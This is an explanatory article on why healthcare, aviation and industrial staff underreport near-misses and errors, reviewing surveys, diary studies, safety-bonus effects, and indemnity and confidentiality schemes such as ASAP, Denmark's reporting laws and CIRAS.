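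Nurses give different answers when researchers ask what they have done rather than what they intend to do. In one study, 89 of the 123 nurses who had experienced an adverse event had not reported it. In an Italian study, 14% said they reported any event they witnessed, while 43% rarely reported one. In Ethiopia, 37% said they reported incidents. These studies cover different countries and ask different questions, so the differences between their percentages don't measure the gap between intention and behaviour. Still, a hospital where 80% of nurses say they favour reporting should not expect them to report 80% of events.

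Even the figures for past behaviour depend on what nurses remember and are willing to admit. Smit and Peddle warn that people answering surveys tend to overstate conduct they think others approve of. They also cite conflicting published estimates. Some put error reporting at 22–39% in the UK and 40–50% in the US, while others put clinicians' reporting of incidents at only 1–3%. The reporting rate in the English case notes was 17% for all incidents and 4% for those that caused harm, and in the American charts it was 14% in one study and about 1% in another. Much of the spread, from 1% to 50%, probably comes from differences in what researchers counted as an event and how they looked for it.

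Comparable figures for doctors are scarcer, and Smit and Peddle's review covered only nurses. In HHS OIG's 2012 study, nurses had filed 31 of the 40 reports, and doctors, pharmacists and everyone else had filed the other nine. This is only an indirect indication of how often doctors report, because HHS OIG did not count how many of the events each group had seen. Nurses spend more time at the bedside, so they may come across more events.

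### Why near-misses are the hardest to count

Almost all of these numbers measure harm, because harm is more likely to be recorded. A patient who gets the wrong drug may need an antidote, a blood test or another week in hospital, all of which will appear in the chart. If a nurse notices the wrong drug in the tray and sends it back to the pharmacy, there may be no record. HHS OIG and Classen's team looked only for injuries to patients, so their counts exclude near-misses. Sari's team did look for harmless incidents, and all 21 that were missing from the notes were minor. The 16% that staff had reported is therefore a share of only the harmless incidents recorded in the notes, and probably overstates the share of all harmless incidents that staff reported.

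Record review is also slow, labour-intensive and expensive, and reviewers often cannot question the people involved, according to *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*. Reviewers also have to judge whether an injury came from the treatment or the disease. In the English study, two nurses screening the same record agreed 84% of the time, and two doctors judging the same case agreed 90% of the time.

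An observer on a hospital ward could see a nurse send a drug back, but only while present, and staff may take more care when watched. Diaries cover more time, but they depend on the same people whose failure to report the researcher is trying to measure, and those people can't record near-misses they didn't notice.

Suppose a ward has 100 near-misses in a month. Staff notice 60 of them, write 40 in a confidential diary and report 10 of those 40 to the hospital. A researcher comparing the diary with the hospital's reports would conclude that staff report 25% of near-misses, when the true figure is 10%. To correct the estimate, the researcher would need to know how many near-misses were missing from the diary.

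Survey figures on near-misses have the same weakness. In a Taiwanese study in Smit and Peddle's review, 41% of nurses said they voluntarily reported near-misses, but other studies in the review found that some nurses did not regard a near-miss as an error, or did not realize they had made one. A nurse who thinks of catching a wrong dose as an ordinary part of the job can sincerely say she reports every near-miss, even though she never reports the wrong dose.

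## Why do staff who see a near-miss not report it?

A nurse who catches a wrong dose and thinks no more about it isn't hiding anything. Other staff know they have seen something worth reporting and keep quiet anyway. Researchers have put forward dozens of reasons for silence, and nearly all of them fall under four headings:

- fear of blame, of losing a job or a reputation, or of angering colleagues
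- futility, meaning the belief that nobody will act on a report
- effort, such as a long form, a forgotten password or a busy shift
- failure to see the event as reportable, because nobody came to harm, somebody fixed it on the spot or the threshold for reporting is unclear

A pilot who misread a chart weighs fear of the consequences, whether a report would change anything, and the effort of filing one, but someone who doesn't see an event as reportable never considers whether to report it.

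### What staff say stops them

*Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in six South Australian hospitals between 2001 and 2003. Nearly three-quarters of those invited answered the anonymous questionnaire, which listed 19 possible reasons for not reporting an incident and asked whether they agreed with each. The table sorts 13 of these reasons under the four headings, which do not come from the paper.

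| Heading | Statement | Doctors who agreed | Nurses who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futility | I never get feedback on what happens next | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| Futility | Reporting is unlikely to change the system | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Effort | The form takes too long | 54.2% | 44.1% |
| Effort | I forget when the ward is busy | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| Not reportable | The incident was too trivial | 51.2% | 41.2% |
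| Not reportable | I see no point in reporting a near-miss | 36.0% | 49.0% |
| Not reportable | I don't know whose job it is to report | 37.9% | 10.8% |
| Fear | Junior staff often get unfair blame | 31.0% | 25.6% |
| Fear | I doubt that the form stays anonymous | 22.6% | 30.0% |
| Fear | I worry about litigation | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Fear | My co-workers may be unsupportive | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| Fear | I don't want to get into trouble | 10.6% | 18.6% |
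| Fear | I worry about disciplinary action | 8.3% | 18.1% |

Nine of the 19 statements were about some form of fear, and no more than 34% of either profession agreed with any one of them. Lack of feedback ranked first in both professions.

That result may not explain why staff stay silent, because a nurse can agree with "I never get feedback" without having kept quiet for that reason. Only about half as many staff agreed that reporting was unlikely to change anything. Similarly, in *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* (Anderson, Stephens and colleagues, 2024), about 64% of surgeons at the University of Kentucky said they heard too little about changes made after reports, yet 72% believed that supervisors acted on safety concerns. Many of these staff seem to think that somebody acts on reports but never hear what was done.

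Fear ranks much higher in some other surveys. Of the 211 cancer-care staff in *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, 60.7% didn't want to get into trouble and 59.2% worried about legal action, while 33.6% complained of getting no feedback. At a Ugandan referral hospital, 65.2% of the 158 staff in *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting* named administrative punishment as a common barrier, and 58.9% named the hospital's failure to protect reporters' confidentiality. For the 308 Jordanian nurses in *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, the main barriers were worry about discipline, fear of blame and forgetting to report.

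Local conditions probably explain part of the difference. The South Australian hospitals used a reporting system that gave reporters statutory immunity, so their staff had less to fear. Evans and colleagues also suspected that some staff had played down their fears in case someone identified them despite the anonymity.

Staff may also name barriers that don't stop them from reporting. The Ugandan study found no statistically significant link between the barriers staff perceived and whether they reported, although with 158 people it could have missed a modest one.

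The largest count of reasons comes from *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017), which found 748 mentions of barriers to reporting in 110 studies published up to May 2014. Fear of adverse consequences accounted for 161 mentions (22%), the reporting process for 110 (15%), and characteristics of the incident, such as how much harm it did, for 92 (12%). Fear's share might be higher, because the review counted the 22 mentions of poor anonymity or confidentiality under the reporting process.

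But Archer and colleagues counted mentions, not people, so a single study that mentioned fear five times could add five to the total. Questionnaires like the South Australian one, which had nine statements about fear and two about futility, also make mentions of fear more likely. The review shows that fear is the barrier researchers write about most often, but not how many reports it prevents.

### When the patient is fine

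Staff are more likely to consider an incident reportable if someone was harmed. In *Barriers to incident reporting in a healthcare system*, Lawton and Parker (2002) gave 315 doctors, nurses and midwives in England nine short scenarios in which a colleague broke a protocol, followed one or improvised where none existed. The patient's outcome in each scenario was good, poor or bad, depending on the version of the questionnaire. *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) reports that staff were more likely to say they would report when the patient came to harm, even though the colleague had behaved the same way. But they were saying what they would do about someone else's mistake, so the result may not hold for what people do about their own.

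In a South Australian survey, only 42% of staff thought they should always report a drug error that somebody caught before the patient received the drug. For a patient's fall, 97% of nurses and 76% of doctors thought they should always report it. Nurses with more than five years' experience were more likely than newer ones to see no point in reporting near-misses (52.5% against 44.0%). The experienced nurses may have come to see catching errors as routine, or they may have sent in enough reports to stop expecting anything to come of them, but the survey data don't distinguish between these explanations.

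Similarly, 25 of the 38 Kentucky surgeons who answered the question said that when a mistake was caught before it reached the patient, staff reported it sometimes or less often. Nineteen of 32 said they typically reported only significant adverse events. This is weak evidence about surgeons in general, because only 39 of the 116 people invited took part, all at one hospital.

Staff's accounts of their own reporting don't quite match the patients' records that Sari and colleagues read, in which harmless incidents were more likely than harmful ones to have a report. The South Australian answers suggest why. Doctors and nurses there said they reported falls most often and pressure sores least often, and seldom reported blood clots after surgery. A fall happens at a particular moment, often in front of a witness, while a pressure sore develops over days and can look like an ordinary complication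 of a long hospital stay. Many of the harmful incidents in the English records may also have developed slowly. If so, staff see harm as a reason to report mainly when it is sudden and has an obvious cause.

Staff may also be unsure which near-misses they should report. For *Beyond the report*, Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 clinicians in the maternity service of a UK teaching hospital and analysed 400 of its incident reports. The clinicians disagreed about which near-misses and events without immediate harm called for a report, so some events were reported twice and others not at all. Near-misses were especially likely to go unreported when mother and baby did well. The reports were largely about record-keeping (29%), communication (26%) and transfers between wards (26%), and contained little about how staff had rescued a situation. Beecham and colleagues think the reporting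 form contributed to this because its mandatory fields and drop-down menus steer people towards certain kinds of event.

The same clinicians also complained that reporting took too much effort and achieved little. They described login problems, complicated forms and no protected time to complete them. One midwife had often filled in the recommendations box but could not recall ever getting a reply. Others received stock answers such as "we are recruiting". All 14 had volunteered to talk about incident reporting, so they probably cared about it more than most of their colleagues. Their complaints still fit the findings of *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025), where unreported near-misses and missing feedback were recurring problems across 15 studies from seven countries.

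Some staff discuss an error with colleagues instead of reporting it. Hoffman's *Physician Attitudes Toward Reporting Errors* summarizes a survey of 1,082 US physicians, who were more likely to discuss errors with colleagues than to report them to a safety programme because they were dissatisfied with the reporting systems. A quarter of the South Australian doctors and 11.5% of the nurses agreed that nothing more was necessary once they had discussed a case with the person involved. The conversation may well teach that person something, but staff on other wards will not hear about the error.

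### Operators who corrected their own mistakes

Van der Schaaf and Kanse re-read 50 near-miss reports from a Dutch chemical plant and found very few in which people described their own errors, even errors they had corrected without any damage. Yet the plant's reporting system had been running for seven years, staff regarded it as free of punishment, and its 200 employees and the contract workers sent in about two reports a day.

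Before collecting new data, the researchers asked managers, safety staff and operators why staff might not report near-misses. Most thought operators might be afraid or ashamed to report their own mistakes.

The researchers then asked one of the plant's five shifts to keep diaries for 15 working days. Whenever operators recovered from one of their own errors, they filled in a short form describing the error, its possible consequences and the recovery. They also said whether they would normally have reported it and explained why in their own words. The diaries were confidential and separate from the plant's reporting system.

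Twenty-one of the 24 operators took part and recorded 33 recovered errors, of which they would have reported three. They gave 32 reasons for not reporting 25 of the others and no reason for the remaining five. Two people sorted the reasons independently and agreed on 28 before settling the rest. Nobody mentioned fear or shame. Operators wrote that the confusing situation was already known, that the reporting system wasn't meant for this kind of event, that they had made the mistake and fixed it themselves, or that the error had no consequences. One had been too busy.

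The operators judged that, without the recovery, the errors in their diaries would on average have had consequences as serious as those of the incidents the plant normally heard about. But at most five of the 33 diary errors had any consequences, all of them minor. Of the 50 reported incidents, 20 led to small repair costs, and in 14 the hazard persisted for a significant time before someone corrected it. Operators seem to have decided what to report by an event's actual outcome rather than its potential one.

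The diaries also indicate how much went unreported. Together, the 21 participants recorded about 2.2 recovered errors each working day, slightly more than the number of reports of every kind that the whole plant submitted.

### Is fear the main reason for near-misses?

There are several ways to reconcile a diary study in which nobody mentioned fear with surveys in which up to two-thirds of staff did.

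The reasons staff give for not reporting depend partly on how a questionnaire asks. If it lists fear of litigation, some people will tick it, whereas an operator given a blank line writes whatever comes to mind. A list can also leave fear out. Van der Schaaf and Kanse describe a 1998 study in which Sharon Clarke offered train drivers six reasons for not reporting. The list included keeping somebody else out of trouble, but not keeping oneself out of trouble.

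People who cite fear may also be reporting what they believe about others. The chemical plant's staff expected fear to be a major reason, but the diaries did not support this. Among the South Australian doctors, the fear statement with the most agreement was that junior staff are unfairly blamed (31.0%), while only 8.3% worried about disciplinary action against themselves.

The oncology questionnaire and the diaries also covered different events. Much of the questionnaire referred to "adverse events", so staff were probably thinking of injured patients and possible lawsuits. The diaries covered errors that operators had already corrected, in a plant that had long ago stopped punishing people who reported.

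The diary study may also have missed some fear. "Nothing came of it" is easier to write than "I was embarrassed", even in a confidential diary. Frightened operators could have declined to take part, as three operators did, or left out their worst errors. The sample is also small. If fear had been a reason for not reporting one in ten of these errors, the chance of finding no such case in 25 would still have been about 7% (0.9^25), assuming the errors were independent.

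In an organization that punishes mistakes, the easiest ones to hide are those that staff correct before they cause harm. When a patient dies or a pipe bursts, managers will probably find out whatever the staff do, so reporting adds little to the risk of punishment. When an operator opens the wrong valve, notices and closes it, a report may be the only way anyone else would find out. The punishment would be lighter than for an accident, but the operator could avoid it almost completely by staying silent.

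The evidence suggests that in organizations that already protect reporters, staff leave near-misses unreported mainly because they don't regard them as reportable, and partly because reporting takes effort and they get too little feedback. Fear probably matters more when someone has been hurt, when the report would implicate a colleague or a superior, and where managers punish honest mistakes. The evidence is indirect, because Evans and colleagues, and Anderson and colleagues, mostly asked about incidents in general. A better test would ask the same staff why they might not report a near-miss and why they might not report an event that caused harm, in hospitals or plants with and without protection for reporters.

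The reason staff don't report affects what a safety manager should try first. Promising the Dutch plant's operators stronger protection would probably have produced few additional reports, because they already felt safe and did not think their own recovered errors belonged in the system.

### Doctors, nurses and rank

In South Australia, nurses were more than twice as likely as doctors to worry about disciplinary action, yet about 89% of nurses had ever filled in an incident form, compared with 65% of doctors. Fear therefore can't explain the gap between the professions. A more likely explanation is that doctors didn't see reporting as part of their work. Only 43% of doctors knew how to get a form, compared with 88% of nurses, and more than a third of doctors didn't know whose job it was to report. In one survey covered by *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution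 of incidents*, nurses were also three times as likely as doctors to report events in which nobody came to harm.

All senior nurses had completed a form, compared with 89% of junior nurses. Among doctors the pattern was reversed. Only 58% of seniors had completed one, compared with 85% of juniors, even though the seniors had had more years to do so. Evans and colleagues suggest that senior doctors may leave the task to their juniors. Contract nurses were also less likely than permanent nurses to have ever filled in a form (57% against 90%), but very few contract nurses took part.

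If juniors do the reporting, they need to feel able to report what their seniors do, and in Kentucky many did not. Nine of the 15 residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 10 of the 24 attending physicians (who supervise them) disagreed that staff felt comfortable speaking up when someone with more authority did something unsafe. The two groups differed more over whether people in authority were open to staff's safety concerns. Sixteen attendings thought so, but only three residents did. These samples are small, but they suggest that a hospital that asks only its senior doctors whether people can speak up may get an overly positive answer.

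In the UK maternity service, staff tended to settle incidents involving colleagues informally, and junior staff especially left bullying and conflict out of their reports for fear of escalation. The reporting system did not let them stay anonymous. The 2025 review contains similar accounts. A clinician in an American study said people might report if they knew their manager would not mark them down for it and their peers would not gossip about them after the shift. A midwife in an English study described a colleague whose incident form had ended up in the bin. That episode gives staff reason to see reporting as both futile and risky, since a manager who can throw a report away may also have a say in the reporter's career.

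### Bonuses for a clean record

Some employers pay staff safety bonuses, which the US Government Accountability Office divided into two types in a 2012 report. Rate-based programmes reward workers for having few or no reported injuries over a set period. Behaviour-based programmes reward them for actions such as reporting near-misses or suggesting improvements.

When a bonus depends on the injury rate, reporting an injury can cost the worker's colleagues money too. Suppose each member of a crew of 20 will receive $500 if the quarter ends without a recorded injury, and in the last week one of them cuts a hand on an unguarded blade. Reporting the cut costs that worker $500 and the other 19 a total of $9,500. Most people would find it hard to face the crew the next day, and a worker who can bandage the hand and carry on has a strong reason to say nothing.

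The bonus in this example doesn't penalize near-miss reports, but it can suppress them indirectly. The worker who hid the cut can hardly report the unguarded blade without inviting questions about the injury. Workers can hide minor injuries but not deaths or explosions, so a site can have an excellent injury record right up to a disaster. According to Business Insurance's *Rate based safety programs may discourage reporting* (2012), GAO gave the example of a Texas City refinery that had tied employees' bonuses to low injury rates, where an explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. This doesn't show that the bonuses caused the explosion, or even that workers there hid injuries, but it does show that a low injury rate can give little reassurance when staff earn money by keeping it low.

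The argument that such bonuses reduce reporting is stronger than the direct evidence for it. GAO examined only six studies, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA needs to improve incentive program policies, GAO says*, and concluded that there was little definitive research, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Some of the 50 experts and industry officials GAO interviewed thought rate-based programmes might discourage reporting, and several gave relatively minor injuries as an example. They had the same worry about compulsory drug and alcohol tests after an incident, which make reporting unpleasant even for someone with nothing to hide.

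GAO estimated from a 2010 survey that 25% of US manufacturers ran some kind of safety incentive programme. It estimated that 22% had rate-based programmes and 14% had behaviour-based ones, so at least 11% must have had both. Workers at those companies could earn one reward for reporting a near-miss and lose another if the event had injured someone.

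## Does protection from discipline bring in more reports?

If fear keeps people quiet in organizations that punish honest mistakes, a believable promise not to punish those mistakes should bring in more reports. Most of the evidence for this comes from comparing the number of reports before and after such a promise. Some of the increases are huge, but they are harder to interpret than they seem.

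### Who makes the promise

Protection from punishment can come from a law, a regulator's assurance about how it will use its powers, an agreement between employer, union and regulator, or a company's own policy. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from GAIN, an aviation network of companies and governments, describes examples of most of these.

| Basis | Example | What it promises | Main exclusions |
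|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Danish aviation, from 2001 | No prosecution or discipline based on a report filed within 72 hours | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse |
| Regulator's assurance | UK Civil Aviation Authority | No legal proceedings over inadvertent breaches that it learns of only from reports | Gross negligence |
| Agreement | US Aviation Safety Action Program | No FAA action over an accepted report, and no company discipline based on one | Deliberate or reckless acts, crime, drugs, alcohol, falsification |
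| Company policy | Alaska Airlines | Generally no discipline after an error investigation | Wilful disregard for safety, a series of careless errors, late or dishonest reports, crime, drugs, alcohol |

Each promise binds only the organization that made it. Alaska Airlines left its pilots, dispatchers and mechanics out of its policy because the FAA licenses them, and the airline could not give them immunity in every case. The UK authority kept the right to act against a licence, saying it would do so for safety and not as punishment, but a pilot who can no longer fly may not see much difference.

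An assurance is also weaker when the law contradicts it. By 2004 New Zealand's aviation authority had for four years taken legal action over reported events only when someone had been reckless. But the Civil Aviation Act still made carelessness an offence, so pilots had to trust the authority's director to remain lenient. The authority believed this was why many people hesitated to report to it.

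### The Aviation Safety Action Program

Unlike the ASRS waiver, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) also binds the employer. The airline, the FAA and the union, if there is one, sign a memorandum of understanding, which any of them can leave at any time. The FAA first published guidance on ASAP in January 1997, according to its *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. The programme began as a trial with one airline's pilots and is now also open to mechanics, flight attendants, dispatchers and ramp workers.

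The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), which Wyvern's *ASAP Client Guide* (2026) still uses as its main reference, describes how a report moves through the programme:

1. An employee sends a report to the airline's ASAP manager, who logs it and passes it to an event review committee. The committee consists of a manager from the airline, a representative of the employees and an FAA inspector.
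2. The committee checks whether any exclusion applies. Since 2018 US law has presumed that a report is acceptable, so the committee needs a reason to turn one away.
3. The members investigate, interview people if necessary and try to reach a consensus. They need not all think a decision is the best one, but each must find it acceptable. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA member decides whether to accept the report.
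4. The committee may ask the reporter to complete some training, mentoring or counselling, which should stay out of the employee's personnel file. Someone who doesn't complete it satisfactorily loses the protection.
5. If a procedure or piece of equipment is at fault, the ASAP manager takes the committee's recommendation to the head of the department concerned. The company can decline it, but the manager records why.
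6. The committee replies to the reporter and closes the case. Once a year it reviews whether its corrective actions have worked.

Suppose the pilot who misread the confusing chart works for an airline with an ASAP agreement. Her mistake was inadvertent, so the committee would probably accept her report. It might recommend a change to the chart and ask her to do a simulator session. The FAA would take no action, and the airline could not use the report to discipline her.

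How an excluded report can be used depends on why the committee excluded it. If the report involves crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification, the FAA can use all of it as evidence and the airline can use it to discipline the employee. If it involves other reckless or deliberate conduct, the FAA may use only basic facts, such as the flight number and the apparent violation, to start its own investigation. The airline may not use the report, but it can act on anything it learned independently.

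A report may also implicate a colleague who has not filed one. The committee can invite the colleague to report and receive the same protection. If the colleague doesn't, the possible violation goes to the FAA for investigation, so the colleague has a strong reason to report.

The FAA says that much of the information in ASAP would otherwise be unobtainable. That claim is plausible given the incentives, but it isn't a measurement. Denmark has published figures from before and after it introduced indemnity.

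### Denmark's two laws

In 1997, Denmark's freedom-of-information law forced the country's Civil Aviation Administration to make the contents of occurrence reports public. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the administration's directors (Christensen, 2007).

Controllers were also failing to report losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, because they feared punishment. In 2000 the chairman of their association went on prime-time television to describe the obstacles to reporting. A parliamentary subcommittee then asked to hear more, and in 2001 Parliament voted unanimously to change the law.

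SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the terms of Denmark's reporting system, drawing on an article by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report certain events or face a fine. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline over what they disclose, apart from the exclusions in the table. Reports are guaranteed confidentiality, and breaching it is an offence. If a pilot reports a situation that a controller caused, the controller is immune only if they report it too.

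Naviair received 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in the system's first year. These numbers, often quoted as a 65-fold rise, cover different ranges of events. According to GAIN, the 15 earlier reports were losses of separation, and Naviair received 40 to 50 reports of those in the first year. Reports of losses of separation therefore rose about threefold. The other 930 or so reports covered events that controllers had apparently not been reporting at all but now had to, such as equipment failures and aircraft departing from their clearances.

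The rise was smaller among pilots, whose reports of operational events increased by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international air navigation conference. The authority received 3,617 reports from across Danish aviation in 2002. By March 2007 the average was still about 3,700 a year, so reporting continued at about the same rate after the publicity had passed.

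Parliament extended the idea to hospitals with the Act on Patient Safety, which took effect in January 2004 and requires staff to report adverse events and near-misses. According to an English translation published by the Health Foundation, a British charity, neither the employer, the National Board of Health nor the courts may punish someone as a result of reporting. *The Danish patient safety experience* (Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues, 2005) explains that the protection covers only the report, so a patient's complaint about the same event can still lead to discipline.

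Hospitals sent in 5,740 reports in the first year, when the board had expected about 3,000. But Copenhagen's hospitals had been running their own scheme since 2002, and their staff filed 6,011 reports in three years, or about 2,000 a year, according to *Adverse events management methods and results of a development project*. So perhaps a third of the national total came from hospitals that were already collecting reports.

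Most events seem to have gone unreported even with a legal guarantee against punishment. *Learning and feedback Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* (Moeller et al., 2016) cites a study of an emergency department, which estimated that 4% of incidents reached the national database. It also cites a 2006 evaluation in which 16% of doctors and 20% of nurses said they had not reported incidents because they doubted that the system could prevent future ones, a doubt that a law against punishing reporters does not address.

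### How much of the rise was indemnity?

Denmark changed several things at once in 2001, so the report counts cannot show how much each change contributed. The law made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment on the same day. Naviair also set up a new investigation department with six investigators and recording specialists, briefed its controllers at length, introduced electronic reporting and began holding safety briefings twice a year.

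The duty to report may have increased reporting as much as the immunity did. A controller who lost separation between two aircraft knew that both crews now had to report it. A controller who stayed silent would risk a fine and have no immunity when the crews' reports arrived. The law made silence riskier as well as making reporting safer, and either change could have produced more reports.

Organizations often introduce indemnity because reporting has collapsed, so some of the rise that follows may be a recovery. If pilots' reports had fallen by half after 1996 and stayed there until 2001, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only 88% of the 1996 level. Christensen doesn't break the fall down by type of report, so this example is only an illustration.

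Denmark provides good evidence that the whole package brought in more reports, because the threefold rise in reported losses of separation is hard to explain by changes in traffic or definitions. The evidence for indemnity on its own is much weaker. A stronger test would introduce indemnity at some airports or hospitals before others, keep the definition of a reportable event the same throughout, and compare the two groups.

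### When frightened people report

A punitive organization can receive many reports and learn little from them. In *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007), Dekker and Laursen followed an anonymous organization of 1,400 people, including 400 front-line operators, for two years. For about the first six months, operators involved in an incident reported it to a line manager, who usually responded with a reminder, coaching or retraining. In one case the organization dismissed a trainee. After those six months, operators could report confidentially to safety staff who were fellow operators.

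Dekker and Laursen interviewed people before and after the change and read the organization's incident reports. After the change, people filed more reports, and the reports were more relevant and detailed, though Dekker and Laursen give no counts.

They had expected fear to suppress reports under the old system, but operators had been quite ready to confess. Owning up first was safer, because other people would probably notice an incident and report it, which could lead to harsher treatment. A quick admission of human error also satisfied the manager and headed off further questions. One operator admitted not telling the truth and said the line manager had encouraged this by assuming a single cause. Fear had led operators to confess, but their short confessions left out what the organization needed to know.

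After the change, operators said they were more willing to report mainly because they could "make a difference", which ranked ahead of the lack of punishment. They liked being interviewed by a colleague who understood the job and being able to comment on a report before it came out. One said the interviewers had raised points the operator hadn't noticed.

Indemnity may still have been necessary for the change, even if it wasn't what people valued most about it. The safety staff could talk openly with operators about what went wrong only because operators no longer expected a reprimand. Operators may also have been polite about the new system, since Dekker and Laursen worked closely with the safety staff who ran it. The operators' admissions that they had misled their managers under the old system are more convincing, because they had little reason to make them up.

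These operators also expected others to discover their incidents, but staff don't expect this of mistakes they can correct unseen. Removing the threat of discipline could therefore increase the number of reports about hidden near-misses, while mainly improving the quality of reports about visible ones.

### What breaks the promise

People can quickly stop reporting when a guarantee fails. In Denmark in 1997, the number of reports halved after the authority had to disclose their contents, although nobody had repealed any protection from punishment. A promise of protection from one body is also of limited use if another can punish the same conduct.

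In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, meant to give a patient a sedative and instead gave vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles. The patient died. Vaught admitted the mistake straight away, but the hospital later dismissed her. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

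The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would discourage nurses from reporting mistakes. That fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction. The fall in Danish reports is firmer evidence that a breach can reduce reporting, although it followed disclosure, not a prosecution. The verdict also concerned a death, whereas a near-miss harms nobody. But a nurse who has just caught herself about to give the wrong drug may not consider that legal difference when deciding whether to report it.

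No hospital's internal policy could have bound the prosecutor. Even a law like Denmark's might not have helped, since it forbids punishment that results from a report but still allows punishment based on other evidence. An employer that promises indemnity should therefore tell staff which bodies have agreed to it and which haven't.

### Does indemnity protect careless people?

ASAP's protection excludes the worst conduct, which partly answers the common objection that indemnity lets careless staff escape the consequences by filling in a form. It doesn't cover flying drunk, falsifying a record or showing what the FAA calls "a gross disregard for, or deliberate indifference to, safety". Reason wrote in his foreword to GAIN's guide that aviation organizations had judged only around 10% of the actions that contributed to bad events to be culpable. That figure is a rough impression, but it suggests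 that the exclusions can be strict without affecting most reporters.

The exclusions do not cover ordinary carelessness. The schemes protect a pilot who should have checked a setting and didn't, because otherwise they would lose the reports they most need. They can still deal with a lack of competence. Naviair can retrain controllers, limit the positions they work or withdraw their certification, and ASAP can exclude someone who repeats a violation after the committee has addressed its cause.

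Alaska Airlines went further, with a policy that allowed discipline for a series of errors that showed a general lack of care. It defined a series as "anything over one", and managers decided whether a case qualified. The rule makes it harder for a careless employee to avoid discipline by reporting repeatedly, but it gives an honest employee who has reported one mistake a reason to hide the next.

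Deciding whether to protect people from discipline is harder after a death. An FAA inspector's complaint that ASAP had accepted a report of a fatal accident prompted the US Department of Transportation inspector general's audit, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009). ASAP's exclusions depend on how somebody behaved, so an accident does not disqualify a report. Denmark's aviation law and ASRS do exclude accidents. Excluding accidents is a poor way to identify carelessness, because two pilots can make the same mistake and only one of them crash. But bereaved families may reasonably want more than retraining, and no list of exclusions settles what they are owed. A near-miss leaves no bereaved family, so protecting people who report one is easier to defend.

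## Must reports be confidential, and who should receive them?

A promise not to discipline people who report won't stop colleagues from gossiping about them or managers from holding grudges. If managers and colleagues never learn who sent a report, they can't hold it against the sender. ASRS and Denmark's aviation scheme therefore offer confidentiality as well as protection from punishment.

Confidential reports fall between open reports, which show managers and colleagues the sender's name, and anonymous reports, whose sender nobody knows.

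| | Open | Confidential | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to report | Lowest where staff fear blame or gossip | Depends on whether staff trust the receiver | Least to fear, unless the event gives the sender away |
| Follow-up questions | Any investigator can ask | Only the receiver can ask | Nobody can ask unless the sender gets back in touch |
| Telling the reporter what happened | Directly | Through the receiver | Only by telling everybody |
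| Malicious use | The sender must answer for a false claim | The receiver can question the sender | Hardest to detect |

CIRAS, the British rail scheme, does not accept anonymous reports because its analysts need to be able to contact the sender. CIRAS asks reporters follow-up questions and tells them how the company responded. Reporters can then ask the company further questions through CIRAS without identifying themselves to the company.

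Anonymous reports are hard to investigate because nobody can question the reporter. If a hospital receives an unsigned note that a pump's alarm failed to sound in an operating theatre, a technician may test the pump and find nothing wrong. Somebody may have muted the alarm, or the theatre may have been too noisy, but the technician can't ask which. *The Anatomy of Incident Reporting*, a handbook chapter from the early 2000s, describes this weakness in an anonymous Swiss scheme for anaesthetists. The scheme's managers could publish a summary of each report but could not investigate further, so other hospitals risked treating a symptom and missing the cause.

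Investigating an anonymous report can also expose its sender. The technician might ask everyone who was in the theatre that day, and the sender would then have to lie or admit to sending the report. With a confidential report, one private phone call to the sender would be enough. An anonymous form could avoid part of this problem by giving each sender a code for reading and answering questions later, but only if the sender comes back to use it.

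Anonymity also makes malicious reports harder to spot. If a company receives ten unsigned complaints about one supervisor, it can't tell whether they came from ten worried people or from one with a grudge. A confidential scheme can at least check who is writing. The *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024) from CHIRP, the British scheme for aviation and shipping, records 63 rejected aviation reports, about 11% of those received. Some were about clashes with managers or terms of employment, and others were incomplete and CHIRP couldn't reach the sender to clarify them. CIRAS also protects everyone else involved in an event and won't pass on a concern about an individual's drinking or drug use, so someone who wants to get a colleague into trouble has little to gain from using it.

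It is harder to estimate how many more people would report if they could do so anonymously. The hospital surveys show that some staff doubt their names will be kept confidential, but they don't measure how many reports that doubt prevents. A fair test would give named forms to some wards and anonymous forms to comparable ones, then count both the total reports and those that led to a repair, because anonymous forms might bring in more reports but fewer that anyone can act on.

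### How a scheme takes the names out

Deleting the name at the top of a report is the easy part, because a job title, a date or a turn of phrase can identify the sender just as well. CIRAS's *Protecting your identity* and its other guidance describe how its analysts deal with this:

1. An analyst phones the reporter at a time when nobody can overhear, and asks about the concern and the reporter's job.
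2. If the reporter has already raised the matter at work, the analyst asks how they worded it, so as not to repeat the wording.
3. The analyst writes a new account with no job titles, and names a location only if enough people work there.
4. If the company needs to see a photograph, CIRAS sends a screenshot with a new file name instead of the original.
5. If the analyst decides that the account would still identify the reporter, CIRAS does not pass it on, and suggests other ways to speak up.
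6. Otherwise CIRAS sends the account to the company and relays the response.
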